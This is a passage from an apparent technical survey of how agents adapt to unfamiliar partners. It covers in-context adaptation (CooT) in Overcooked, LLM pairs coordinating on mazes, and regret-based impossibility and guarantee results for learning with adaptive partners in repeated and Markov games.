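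### Adapting without changing the network

Updating a network's weights is a slow way to learn about one partner. With in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the network instead reads a record of recent play before choosing each action. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to do this in Overcooked.

They started with 36 partners, most of which had hidden preferences. One might lose points for picking up onions, for example, and another might gain points for standing still. Each had a matching agent trained as its best response. A training example for CooT consists of three things:

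- a record of five games between one partner and its best response;
- a kitchen situation drawn separately from the recordings;
- the action that the best response would take in that situation.

CooT learns to predict the third from the first two. The situation doesn't follow on from the record, so CooT can't succeed by continuing the sequence and has to infer what kind of partner it has.

CooT starts with an empty record for each new partner, adds each game when it ends, and keeps only the five most recent. Wang and colleagues tested it for 50 consecutive games with each of 10 to 15 partners per kitchen. The table gives the average reward as a percentage of what each partner's best response earned. The population method is Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which also trains with partners who have hidden preferences. The last column shows the results for a network that imitates the best responses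 without reading any record.

| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | HSP with weight updates | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 47 | 49 | 49 | 31 |
| Coordination Ring with several recipes | 50 | 33 | 33 | 10 |
| Counter Circuit | 30 | 23 | 22 | 11 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 62 | 63 | 63 | 53 |
| Bothway Coordination | 96 | 53 | 54 | 94 |
| All five | 57 | 44 | 44 | 40 |

CooT's reward rose during the first 15 games and then held steady in most kitchens. Fifteen games take about ten minutes at the game length used in the later human tests. Fifty games of weight updates did not improve HSP's reward, which fits the Hanabi result. Its reward hardly changed at low learning rates and fell by about a quarter at the highest rate.

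But CooT still lost 43% of the available reward on average. It did no better than HSP in two of the five kitchens. In Bothway Coordination, plain imitation did almost as well, so adaptation contributed little to CooT's high score there.

Training CooT took about 19 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to produce the partners and their best responses. Each decision took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for HSP. CooT used no recordings of the test partners, but it needed enough training partners. Cutting them from 36 to 12 reduced its reward in Coordination Ring by 24%.

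### Switching partners

Wang and colleagues also switched CooT's partner without warning. They used three partners in Coordination Ring: one that avoided standing still, one that tended to stand still, and one that avoided picking up dishes. CooT took between one and six games to recover, averaging 3.7 across the six possible switches. TALENTS passed a similar test by giving less weight to older evidence.

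"Recovery" here means returning to what CooT normally earned with the new partner, which in this kitchen was about half of what a best response would earn. The slowest recoveries took five or six games, about as long as it takes for the old partner to disappear from a five-game record, so they may have happened mainly because the misleading games dropped out. The three faster recoveries, after one or two games, are better evidence that CooT can recognise a change of partner.

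Average reward in this kitchen rose from 34 with a record of one or three games to 41 with five, then fell to 36 with seven. Wang and colleagues suggest that older games become misleading because CooT's own behaviour has changed since they were played. This is plausible, but the fall is not much larger than the usual variation between training runs, so it could be due to chance.

### Why another test found no improvement

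*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests two standard in-context methods in a harder version of Overcooked. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer on recordings of a learner that improves from beginner to expert with one partner. The transformer learns to predict the learner's next action, in the hope that it will also improve when paired with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, whose design CooT adapts, predicts an expert's action from a set of past experiences.

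Neither Algorithm Distillation nor the Decision-Pretrained Transformer improved during 100 games with a new partner. In familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and an agent that acted at random both averaged 7.4. In unfamiliar kitchens, the random agent averaged 8.0, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 6.9 and Algorithm Distillation 2.6.

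Jing and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. They gave the networks their teammates' most recent actions as input, extended the memory from 500 steps to up to 10,000, and tried larger networks with more training. Some scores changed, but the curves stayed flat. A different training method, which maximised reward directly instead of predicting actions, did no better.

The contrast with CooT is puzzling because the benchmark had more training partners and far more data.

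| | CooT | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 36 | 80 |
| Training data | 315,000 examples | about 150 million steps |
| Test partners | trained agents, mostly with hidden preferences | hand-written programs |
| What the agent sees | the whole kitchen | a 5 × 5 area |
| Recipe | same rules throughout | changes after each delivery |

Unfamiliar test partners may explain part of why there was little improvement from game to game on the benchmark, but they can't explain all of it. CooT's test partners were new, but they came from the same kind of training as its practice partners. The benchmark's test partners were programs that followed fixed rules, and they usually chose a different action from the training partners in the same situation. Jing and colleagues also tested new partners trained by reinforcement learning. Scores rose somewhat, but there was still little improvement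 from game to game.

Limited vision probably contributes, because an agent that sees only a small area may not know where its teammate is or what is in the pot, even when it is told the teammate's last action. The training recordings also cover only the first 100 steps of each 400-step game, so they leave out most of the evidence about how a partner finishes a task.

The scores may also understate how well the methods adapt. In four of the six familiar kitchens, both methods scored 40 with the most capable type of partner and 0 with the two least capable types. The random agent scored between 35 and 40 with the most capable type and between −5 and 0 with the two least capable, so the result in these kitchens seems to depend almost entirely on the partner. Without a best response for comparison, it's unclear how much a perfect teammate could have gained.

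The failure is clearer in a fifth kitchen, where wrong deliveries lose points. The random agent averaged 0, Algorithm Distillation −7.9 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −15.9. The latter two could deliver soup but not the right one, and they were still making wrong deliveries after 100 games.

Nobody has tested CooT on this benchmark or varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown. CooT's success is also unusual within its own study. Two other methods that summarise recent games, HSP-meta and PACE, earned only 29% and 24% of the best-response reward, less than HSP earned without any summary. In-context adaptation to a partner is possible in a few games, but giving a network a memory doesn't reliably produce it.

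### Language models that must agree on a route

Large language models can also adapt within a conversation and explain their conventions to each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 of them on mazes. Two models each received a map of the same 6 × 6 maze with about half of the squares hidden. They had up to 50 messages to find a route, had to agree on every move, and could use any format.

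The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance remaining from the last valid position. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the pair stops 2 steps short, they score 0.75. As a baseline, each model also solved mazes alone, given both half-maps. Almost all of them did significantly worse when working with a copy of themselves, so the need to combine two maps doesn't fully explain the loss.

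Some of these failures were ordinary miscoordination. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. One sentence about the coordinates would have prevented the mistake, but it wasn't obvious because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order.

The opening messages had a large effect. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 began, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing information. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. Two weak models also did better when o3 wrote the first message and a weak model then took its place. The longer two weak models had been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3.

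This suggests that adapting to a partner doesn't always help. By copying GPT-4.1 mini's style, o3 became easier to predict but gave up the more useful convention. These models are from 2025, but newer ones still struggle even with simpler tasks. Hayler and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of nine small coordination games, although each was playing with a copy of itself.

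The maze pairs needed no practice games or extra training. Their replies take more computation as the conversation grows, because each model rereads all of it each time. If messages average 200 tokens, a model in a 50-message conversation reads an average of about 4,900 tokens per reply, plus the instructions.

### Partners who do not adapt back

Apart from the language models, almost all the partners in these tests were fixed, and the exceptions changed only when an experimenter replaced them. Nekoei and colleagues leave learning partners to future work. Jing and colleagues kept partners fixed so that any adaptation could come only from the agent under test. Fixed partners make it easy to measure how quickly an agent adapts, but tests with them can't show what happens when the partner is also adapting to the agent.

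CooT's human study comes closer. Thirty-six people each played eight consecutive games with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with MEP, the next best, and half of them chose CooT as their favourite. But people can learn an agent's habits over eight games, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the adjustment came from CooT. One player wrote that CooT "found my behavior pattern", while another complained that it "refused to adapt to my strategy".

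A learning partner can also change which agent is better. Suppose Alice and Bob can use either of two Hanabi conventions, one worth 20 points per game and the other 25. Bob starts with the first but will switch if he sees Alice use the second for ten games. If Alice adopts Bob's convention at once, they score 20 per game. If she keeps to the second, they score perhaps 5 per game until Bob switches, which leaves them 150 points behind after ten games. They then score 25 per game, so they catch up after 30 more games and stay ahead.

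If Bob were fixed, Alice would lose 15 points in every game by waiting for him to adapt. A test with fixed partners will therefore always favour an agent that adapts quickly, even if the partners it will eventually meet would have switched to a better strategy had it waited. Training with partners who adapt is one way to teach Alice when to wait.

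## The proof that no learner cooperates with every adaptive partner

Most of the methods so far give Alice some idea of what Bob might be like before they meet. She could instead treat him as part of an environment that changes in unknown ways, try several strategies and keep whichever earns the highest reward. She would then need no prior, population of simulated partners or recordings. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that this approach can't work with every adaptive partner in a repeated matrix game, even if Bob always forgives her mistakes.

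### Longer and longer trials

The strategic experts algorithm, which de Farias and Megiddo (2003) presented in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, is a good example of the approach. An expert here is any strategy that Alice might follow, such as "always play action 1". The algorithm runs in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. With probability 1/i, pick an expert at random. Otherwise, pick the one with the highest average payoff so far.
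2. If this is the nth time Alice has picked that expert, follow it for n rounds.
3. Update the expert's average payoff, counting only the rounds in which Alice followed it.

Random picks become rare but never stop. Alice makes about 7.5 of them on average in the first 1,000 phases.

The trials get longer because Bob's reactions take time to show. De Farias and Megiddo illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players have separate payoffs. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Bob plays tit-for-tat, so he cooperates in the first round and then copies Alice's previous action. If she switches from defecting to cooperating, she gets 0 in the first round and 2 in each round after, for an average of 2 − 2/n over n rounds. If she switches from cooperating to defecting, her average is 1 + 2/n. Defecting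 therefore has the higher average in one-round trials (3 against 0), the two actions tie in four-round trials, and cooperating has the higher average in ten-round trials (1.8 against 1.2). With ever longer trials, the algorithm learns to cooperate. Algorithms that minimise external regret learn to defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff against any fixed record of Bob's moves.

De Farias and Megiddo proved that, whatever Bob does, Alice's long-run average payoff is at least as high as the average that any expert earned in the rounds when she followed it. But an expert might have earned much more if she had followed it from the start. They also proved that Alice does as well as the best expert would have done alone, but for this they had to assume that Bob recovers quickly from whatever she did before.

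Similar methods use different schedules. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004) generalises the algorithm, and *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) presents a closely related one called Follow or Explore.

### Counting Bob's reactions

Unlike external regret, the policy regret that Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) define in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* counts how Bob would have reacted if Alice had played differently. For shared payoffs, Alice's average policy regret over s rounds is the expected value of

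max over e of (1/s) × Σ [G(e, bₙᵉ) − G(aₙ, bₙ)],

where bₙᵉ is the action that Bob would have taken in round n if Alice had followed e from the start. (If Bob or Alice acts at random, the maximum applies to the expected payoffs.) External regret has the same formula with Bob's recorded action bₙ in place of bₙᵉ. In the endless mismatch between two fictitious players, Alice's external regret was 1/2 per round, but her policy regret is 1.

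Loftin and Oliehoek use the long-run version, which they call adaptive regret:

max over e in E of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

Here φ is Bob's strategy, π is Alice's, V is her expected long-run average payoff and E is a finite set of experts. (It is unrelated to the adaptation regret in the Hanabi tests.)

A learner with low external regret can have high policy regret. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, always defecting has almost no external regret but a policy regret of 1 per round. Always cooperating has no policy regret, but its external regret is 1 per round, because defecting against Bob's recorded cooperation would have earned 3 instead of 2. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that in some environments with short memories, no sequence of actions keeps both kinds of regret low.

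A learner can even reduce its external regret by making all of its options worse. Suppose that whenever Alice takes a certain action, Bob responds in the next round with a move that earns her nothing whatever she does. If she keeps repeating that action, she earns nothing, but no other action would have earned more against Bob's recorded moves. Arora and colleagues describe such an algorithm as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", where the competitors are the fixed actions it is compared with.

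### A partner who never forgives

Policy regret is a stricter standard, and Alice can't always keep it low. Loftin and Oliehoek show this with a game in which Alice has two actions and Bob has three. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob is a grim-trigger partner who favours either action 1 or action 2. He plays his favourite as long as Alice plays the same action. If she ever plays the other one, from then on he plays action 3 and they earn 1 per round.

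Alice could earn 2 per round with either kind of Bob if she knew which kind he was. But she has to choose her first action before she sees his. If her first action is 1 with probability p, her long-run average is at most 1 + p with the Bob who favours 1 and 2 − p with the Bob who favours 2. The lower of these is highest when p = 1/2, so the most she can guarantee is 1.5.

Arora and colleagues had already proved a general result of this kind. Whatever algorithm Alice uses, she must take some action in round 1 with a positive probability p. An opponent can make her lose 1 in every later round if she took that action in round 1, and nothing if she took any other. Her expected policy regret then grows by p per round. If she has ten actions, she must take at least one of them with a probability of 0.1 or more.

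De Farias and Megiddo give an example in which even a long opening doesn't help. The opponent chooses a secret sequence of heads and tails, then plays at random for that many moves. If Alice played the secret sequence during those moves, he becomes easy to beat. Otherwise he keeps playing at random. If the sequence has ten moves, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of playing it, and she can learn nothing about it from his opening moves.

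Loftin and Oliehoek accept that such grim-trigger strategies may seem unrealistic among people trying to cooperate, but they think an agent might reasonably fall back on a safe strategy if its partner behaves unexpectedly at first. For their main result, they make cooperation easier by ruling out permanent punishment, and ask whether Alice can then succeed.

### Partners who forgive, quickly or slowly

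De Farias and Megiddo's second guarantee requires Bob to be flexible. This means that each expert e has a long-run value μₑ and that, after any history of play, following e for s rounds satisfies

E |average payoff over those s rounds − μₑ| ≤ c / sʳ,

for constants c and r, with r greater than 1/4. The constants must be the same for every history. Alice can therefore decide in advance how long a trial has to be, and nothing she did earlier can make it misleading. Tit-for-tat is flexible, because the averages in the Prisoner's Dilemma example were never more than 2/n from their long-run values.

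Loftin and Oliehoek drop the speed requirement. They call Bob open-ended if

V(e, φ | h) = μₑ

for every expert e and every history h. If Alice commits to an expert, she eventually gets its full value whatever she did before, but it may take any amount of time. A grim-trigger partner is neither flexible nor open-ended, because her past actions permanently change what her experts can earn.

Fictitious play shows why the difference matters. Suppose Bob uses it in the game above, with equal starting weights, and Alice plays action 1 for 100 rounds, then action 2 for 50. Over those 150 rounds, action 1 would have earned Bob a total of 200, compared with 150 for action 3 and 100 for action 2. He therefore keeps playing action 1, and Alice earns nothing in the last 50 rounds. If she continued with action 2, he would switch to it after about another 50 rounds, and she would earn 2 per round from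 then on.

After 1,000 rounds of action 1, a 500-round trial would still have an error of 2, despite being ten times as long, while c/sʳ shrinks towards zero as s grows. No fixed c and r can cover every history, so fictitious play is not flexible. However, Loftin and Oliehoek prove that it is open-ended with respect to fixed actions in all fully cooperative games with finitely many actions. Once Alice commits to an action, its share of her record approaches 100%, so Bob's best response to her record becomes his best response to that action.

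This can mislead the strategic experts algorithm. Suppose matching on action 1 pays 1, matching on action 2 pays 2, and Bob uses fictitious play. If Alice has followed "always play 1" for 1,000 phases, she has played action 1 for 500,500 rounds. Bob won't switch until she has played action 2 about half as often as action 1. But she tries action 2 only when she picks at random, and by then her next trial will probably last fewer than ten rounds. In Follow or Explore, trials can lengthen as the history grows, but only more slowly than the fourth root of its length, which is ten after 10,000 rounds. Getting a partner who uses fictitious play to switch requires trials that grow in proportion to the history.

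If Alice knew that Bob used fictitious play, she could calculate how long she needed to test each action, test each one once, and commit to the best. Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem means that no such schedule works for every open-ended partner.

### A learner that eventually commits

The proof uses the matching game with N actions instead of two. The experts are the N fixed actions. A partner who chooses uniformly at random in every round is useful for comparison, because Alice earns 1/N with him whatever she does.

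Suppose first that Alice's algorithm always commits to one action eventually. Loftin and Oliehoek construct a Bob who reveals his preference too late:

1. Imagine Alice playing with the random partner. The probability that she will still change her action after round τ falls towards zero as τ grows. Choose a τ that makes it at most δ, where δ is any small positive number.
2. Among the cases in which she has committed by round τ, find the action she commits to least often. Since there are N actions, she chooses it at most 1/N of the time. Make it Bob's favourite.
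3. Let Bob play at random for τ rounds. After that, he plays his favourite whenever Alice played it in the previous round, and otherwise he plays at random.

This Bob is open-ended. From any history, committing to his favourite action eventually earns 1 per round, and committing to any other action earns 1/N. But if Alice has committed to another action by round τ, he looks exactly like the random partner, so she never finds out that his favourite would eventually earn 1 per round.

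She earns at most 1 per round if she hasn't committed by round τ or has committed to his favourite, which happens with a probability of at most δ + 1/N. In all other cases she earns 1/N. Her long-run average is therefore at most δ + 2/N, and her policy regret is at least

(N − 2)/N − δ.

With ten actions, this is about 0.8. For example, suppose Alice tries each action for 1,000 rounds and then commits to the one that scored best. If Bob plays at random for those 10,000 rounds, all ten actions score about 0.1, and her choice depends on chance. She has at most a 10% chance of picking his favourite, so her expected score is at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 per round, when she could have scored 1.

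### A learner that never stops exploring

Alice could avoid that mistake by never committing, as in the strategic experts algorithm, which keeps making random picks. Loftin and Oliehoek show that this algorithm fails against a Bob who holds out longer than each of Alice's trials.

A new trial begins whenever Alice changes her action. Bob knows her algorithm, though not the outcomes of her coin tosses, so he can calculate how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He plays at random for that long. If she is still playing the same action afterwards, he matches it until she changes.

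This Bob is even more forgiving. If Alice committed to any action, he would eventually match it and they would earn 1 in every round. But she nearly always gives up before he does so. If she doubled the length of each trial, for instance, he would double the length of his random play.

When her trial lengths are random, Bob can't be certain to outlast her, so he becomes more cautious over time. He waits long enough in trial i, counting from 0, that she outstays him with a probability of at most δ/2ⁱ⁺¹. These probabilities add up to at most δ over the whole infinite game. Except in those cases, she sees only random play and earns 1/N, so her policy regret is at least

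(N − 1)/N − δ,

or about 0.9 with ten actions. De Farias and Megiddo's first guarantee still holds, but it is no help here. Alice does as well as each expert did while she was following it, which was 0.1 per round.

### A learner that may do either

An algorithm could also decide at random whether to ever commit. Let γ be the probability that Alice never commits when she plays with the random partner. Her regret is at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ with the Bob who reveals his preference late, and at least γ × [(N − 1)/N − δ] with the Bob who outlasts her.

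Raising γ lowers the first bound and raises the second, so Alice does best by making them equal. Loftin and Oliehoek simplify the calculation by replacing N − 1 in the second bound with N − 2. If x = (N − 2)/N − δ, the bounds x − γ and γx are equal when γ = x/(1 + x). Both are then x²/(1 + x), which is at least x²/2 because x is less than 1. This gives the theorem. For any N of 3 or more and any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended Bob with whom Alice's policy regret is at least

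½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]².

The table gives the bounds as δ approaches zero.

| Number of actions | Always commits eventually | Never stops exploring | Any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

The general bound approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows. For the two-action matching game it is zero, but only because the proof rounds down. Without the rounding, Alice's regret with the late-revealing Bob is at least (1 − γ)(1 − 1/N)², ignoring δ. With two actions, this is (1 − γ)/4, and her regret with the Bob who outlasts her is at least γ/2. Both bounds equal 1/6 when γ = 1/3, and changing γ raises one of them, so whatever γ is, she loses at least 1/6 per round with one of the Bobs.

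Alice also fails under a more lenient measure, open-ended regret, which Loftin and Oliehoek define by comparing her with what each expert could earn after the worst possible history. Permanent mistakes don't count against her under this measure. In the grim-trigger game, she would be compared only with the 1 per round that remains after Bob has withdrawn. But an open-ended Bob gives each expert the same long-run value after every history, so the two measures agree and the same bound applies. Alice fails with him because she can't discover what he would reward.

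Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. The measure they study is the same as adaptive regret when strategies can depend on history without restriction. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They therefore limit how strongly strategies can depend on history before looking for algorithms that work.

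### How much this says about real partners

The theorem constructs a different Bob for each of Alice's algorithms, so it doesn't show that any one Bob defeats every Alice. An Alice who knew either of the Bobs in the proof could easily cooperate with him. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often she would meet partners like them. Real partners rarely know Alice's algorithm in the detail the construction requires, but the fictitious play example shows that a partner using an ordinary learning rule can also make short trials useless without knowing anything about her.

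These Bobs are also strange teammates, because Loftin and Oliehoek allow Bob any strategy and don't consider his payoffs. When Alice commits to the wrong action, the late-revealing Bob keeps choosing at random forever, although copying her would raise their shared payoff from 0.1 to 1. He is cooperative only in the sense that Alice could have done well with him by playing something else.

Using long-run averages makes the theorem stronger but less practical. No finite number of bad rounds affects Alice's score, so she can practise for as long as she likes, and she still fails. But Bob can also wait as long as he likes to reveal his preference. If he waits a million rounds, the missed reward counts as a loss, even though Alice would have missed nothing in a game of 1,000 rounds. The bound of 0.32 per round therefore doesn't predict the loss in a game of any particular length.

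Some of the partners may also be impossible to program. The late-revealing Bob is simple, because he needs only a fixed action and a fixed round number. But to outlast Alice, Bob has to simulate her algorithm until the probability that she has changed her action is high enough. The simulation ends if she is certain to change eventually, but it could run forever if she may already have committed, because the probability might never get high enough.

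Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner can avoid regret with every computable open-ended partner. The unrounded bound narrows the possibilities. A learner with any chance of committing when its partner plays at random will lose something to the late-revealing Bob, who is computable. A learner that never commits with any partner will lose to a Bob who can compute how long to wait. A learner that avoids regret with all of them would therefore have to explore forever with a random partner but be able to commit in other circumstances.

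### Requiring Bob to be rational

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting Bob's reasons for adapting instead of how long he takes. Under their first proposal, computational rationality, Bob has beliefs about Alice's strategy and uses the simplest of the strategies that earn the most given those beliefs. They measure simplicity by the size of the machine needed to carry out the strategy. Since reacting to Alice generally takes a larger machine than ignoring her, Bob adapts only if he expects to gain from it.

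In the two-by-three game, suppose Bob is sure that Alice will always play 1. Always playing 1 earns him as much as the grim-trigger strategy and is simpler, so he has no reason to threaten her. If he thinks she is equally likely to always play 1 or always play 2, any fixed action earns 1 on average. Watching her first action and matching it earns 2 in the long run, so adapting is worth the extra complexity. Grim trigger would earn only 1.5 on average, because there is a one-half chance that Bob would withdraw from an Alice he could have matched.

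The second proposal borrows the cognitive hierarchy model from economics. Level 0 strategies are stationary, and a strategy at any higher level is a best response to some belief about the levels below it. Alice would assume that Bob is at or below a certain level. This resembles the nested beliefs of an I-POMDP, but here the limit on levels is an assumption about Bob that a proof could use. A level 1 Bob adapts because he is working out which fixed strategy Alice follows, so he has no reason to hide his preference or wait for her to give up.

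Neither proposal comes with an algorithm or a guarantee. Both depend on Bob's beliefs, which Alice can't see. If he is wrongly convinced that she will always play 1, always playing 1 is rational for him, and she will have to play 1 too.

Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, judge Bob by his results instead of his beliefs. One of their definitions calls him consistent if his external regret stays low whatever his partner does. They cite the 2022 theorem as showing that no agent can cooperate with every consistent partner. But the late-revealing Bob is not consistent, because his external regret is 0.9 per round when Alice commits to the wrong one of ten actions. If the payoffs are shared and Alice knows them, she can cooperate with any consistent Bob by always playing her half of an optimal pair of actions. To keep his regret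 low, he must then almost always play a best response, which earns them both the maximum.

Cooperation becomes harder when each player's payoffs are private, as in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024). That paper considers populations whose members are consistent and cooperate well with one another. They may do this through a secret handshake, an opening sequence of moves from which each player learns what the other wants. If Alice, an outsider, gets the handshake wrong, Bob falls back on protecting his own payoff, and she may never learn what he wants. Consistency and cooperation within a population therefore do not guarantee zero-shot cooperation with outsiders.

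Alice could learn the handshake from recordings of the population, but she might need a lot of them. With N actions and k opening rounds, the two players can produce N²ᵏ different openings. If each opening can signal a different pair of preferences, she has to see nearly all of them to be confident of getting the next one right. That is about 1,000 openings for a five-round handshake with two actions, and about a million for a three-round handshake with ten. But if Bob is also consistent, Alice needs to imitate the population only until she knows what he wants. She can then commit to a strategy that makes cooperating his best response.

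## Guarantees when the partner's adaptation is restricted

The impossibility theorem allows Bob to adapt in any way that eventually forgives Alice, so a guarantee requires stronger assumptions about him. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) works out how much stronger they must be in tasks with a changing state. The paper is about opponents, but most of its argument also applies to partners.

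Suppose Alice and Bob work T shifts together in a kitchen. Each shift has H steps, the kitchen has S possible states, and Alice has A actions to choose from. Before each shift she fixes a strategy, which names an action for every state at every step. Bob's response rule then determines his strategy from hers for that shift and all earlier ones. Game theorists call such a task a Markov game. Alice knows the rewards and sees the state and Bob's actions, but she doesn't know his response rule or how their actions change the state. Her policy regret is now the gap between her total reward and what she would have earned by using the best single strategy for all T shifts.

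### Narrowing down Bob's responses

If Bob has unlimited memory, he can penalize Alice for the first shift forever, so her regret can grow in proportion to T, as in the repeated games of Arora, Dekel and Tewari.

Forgetting isn't enough if Bob's response rule keeps changing. Suppose he ignores Alice completely but has L strategies of his own and switches between them in an order that she can't predict. Nobody tells her which one he is using, so her records mix L different tasks together. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that her regret can then be of order

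√(T × (SA/L)ᴸ).

With S = L = 20 and A = 2, this is √(T × 2²⁰). Ignoring constant factors, it exceeds T, the regret of an Alice who learns nothing, for the first million shifts.

Now suppose that Bob's response rule never changes and depends only on Alice's strategy for the current shift. He can still make learning hopeless:

1. The kitchen passes through the same states whatever the two of them do.
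2. Alice earns nothing until the last step, when she earns 1 if Bob serves the soup.
3. Bob serves only if her strategy for the shift matches one secret strategy exactly.

All the other strategies earn 0 and get the same behaviour from Bob. Alice therefore learns from a failure only that this strategy was not the secret one, and she has to try them one by one. If she can choose any deterministic strategy, she has A^(HS) options. With two actions, five states and ten steps, that is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. At one shift per second, trying them all would take about 36 million years.

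The remaining restriction is that Bob responds to similar strategies in similar ways. The exact form of this restriction requires that his behaviour in a given state at a given step depend only on what Alice's strategy does in that state at that step. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call this consistency, but "local response" is a clearer name, because other work calls a partner consistent if he keeps his external regret low. The Bob with the secret strategy does not respond locally, because what he does at the last step depends on what Alice planned for the first step.

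With a local response rule, Alice has much less to learn. She needs to know only how Bob responds to each of her actions in each state at each step. There are H × S × A such responses, which is 100 in the example instead of 10¹⁵.

| Bob's response | Alice's policy regret over T shifts |
|---|---|
| Can depend on her whole past | can grow in proportion to T |
| Ignores her, but changes unpredictably between L strategies | can be of order √(T × (SA/L)ᴸ) |
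| Follows a fixed rule based on her current strategy | can be of order T or the number of her strategies, whichever is smaller |
| Follows a fixed rule that is also local | at most of order √T |

The first three rows describe the worst-case Bob of each kind. The last row gives a guarantee, where "of order √T" omits a factor that grows only polynomially with the numbers of steps, states and actions.

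### An optimistic learner

The algorithm behind the guarantee always acts on the most favourable view that its data allow. Before each shift, Alice does the following:

1. She estimates how actions change the state by counting what happened in earlier shifts.
2. For each step, state and action of hers, she lists every probability distribution over Bob's actions that fits his recorded responses nearly as well as the best-fitting one.
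3. She calculates an optimistic value for each of her strategies. This assumes the most favourable distribution on each list and adds a bonus for combinations of state and actions that she has rarely seen.
4. She plays the strategy with the highest optimistic value and records the result.

If the chosen strategy is as good as she estimated, she loses nothing. If it isn't, her estimates were too optimistic, and the shift gives her data about the situations she misjudged. An estimate based on n observations typically has an error proportional to 1/√n, and summing 1/√n from n = 1 to T gives about 2√T. Her average regret per shift therefore falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many shifts.

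If Bob's response depends on her last m strategies, every change of strategy has a drawback, because for the next m − 1 shifts he is still partly responding to the old ones. A second algorithm therefore repeats each strategy for a long block of shifts and ignores the first m − 1 shifts of each block. It rules out strategies that look poor and rarely changes strategy.

Regret still grows as √T, but Alice must know an upper limit on m. The bound also gets worse if some situations are rare. Its main part is proportional to 1/√d*, where d* is roughly the smallest nonzero probability of any strategy reaching any situation. If d* is 1%, that part is ten times as large as when d* is 1. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some such dependence is unavoidable but could not prove it.

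These guarantees limit the data Alice needs, all of which comes from playing with Bob himself, but not the computation. Step 3 has to evaluate every strategy, so in the kitchen example Alice must compare 10¹⁵ strategies before each shift, even though she has only 100 responses to learn. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave open whether a computationally efficient algorithm exists.

### What carries over to partners

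The √T guarantees don't depend on Bob's payoffs, so they hold whether he is an opponent or shares Alice's reward. The impossibility results apply less well to a Bob who shares her reward. If the Bob with the secret strategy did, he would give up a point himself in every shift when he refused to serve. That example shows that a fixed response rule is not enough on its own, but it doesn't show that learning is hard with a partner who wants the reward.

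The local response condition also excludes some sensible partners. Suppose a delivery needs an onion and a dish. Bob picks up one of them at step 1 while Alice waits, and Alice picks one up at step 2. Bob should take whichever item he doesn't expect Alice to take. But Alice waits at step 1 whether she plans to take the onion or the dish, so her two strategies are identical at that step, and a local response rule would make Bob pick up the same item in both cases.

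Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend the condition by arguing that an opponent who has figured out Alice's strategy and plays optimally would satisfy it. The onion example shows that this is not true in general, because the best action now can depend on what the other player will do later. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also allow approximately local responses, but only if the probability of each of Bob's actions changes by a limited factor. If Bob switches completely from onion to dish, the change exceeds any such limit.

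*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T guarantee to tasks in which neither player sees the whole state. Bob's response at a step may change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in what he would expect Alice to do at that step, given what he has seen. This replaces the requirement that he respond identically when her behaviour at a step is identical. Alice's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state within a few steps. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on the square root, even when Bob never adapts. The limit on Bob's response is more realistic for a partner who sees only part of the kitchen, but it still excludes the Bob who plans around Alice's next move, because he may change his response at step 1 when her behaviour at that step has not changed.

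### Forgetting gradually

In these Markov games, Bob's memory covers only Alice's strategies, so once she has repeated a strategy for m shifts, nothing she did before that can affect him. In a repeated matrix game, players usually respond to both players' past actions. A short memory then guarantees much less because, as Liu and colleagues point out, players can store information about the distant past in their recent actions.

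For example, the grim-trigger partner in the two-by-three game needs to remember only the previous round. If he played the punishing action 3 in that round, he plays it again, because he can infer from his own last action that she once made a mistake.

Liu and colleagues therefore require Bob's memory to fade. Take two histories that end with the same L rounds but differ before that. The probability that he takes any given action may differ between them by a factor of at most

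1 / (1 − γ^(L+1)),

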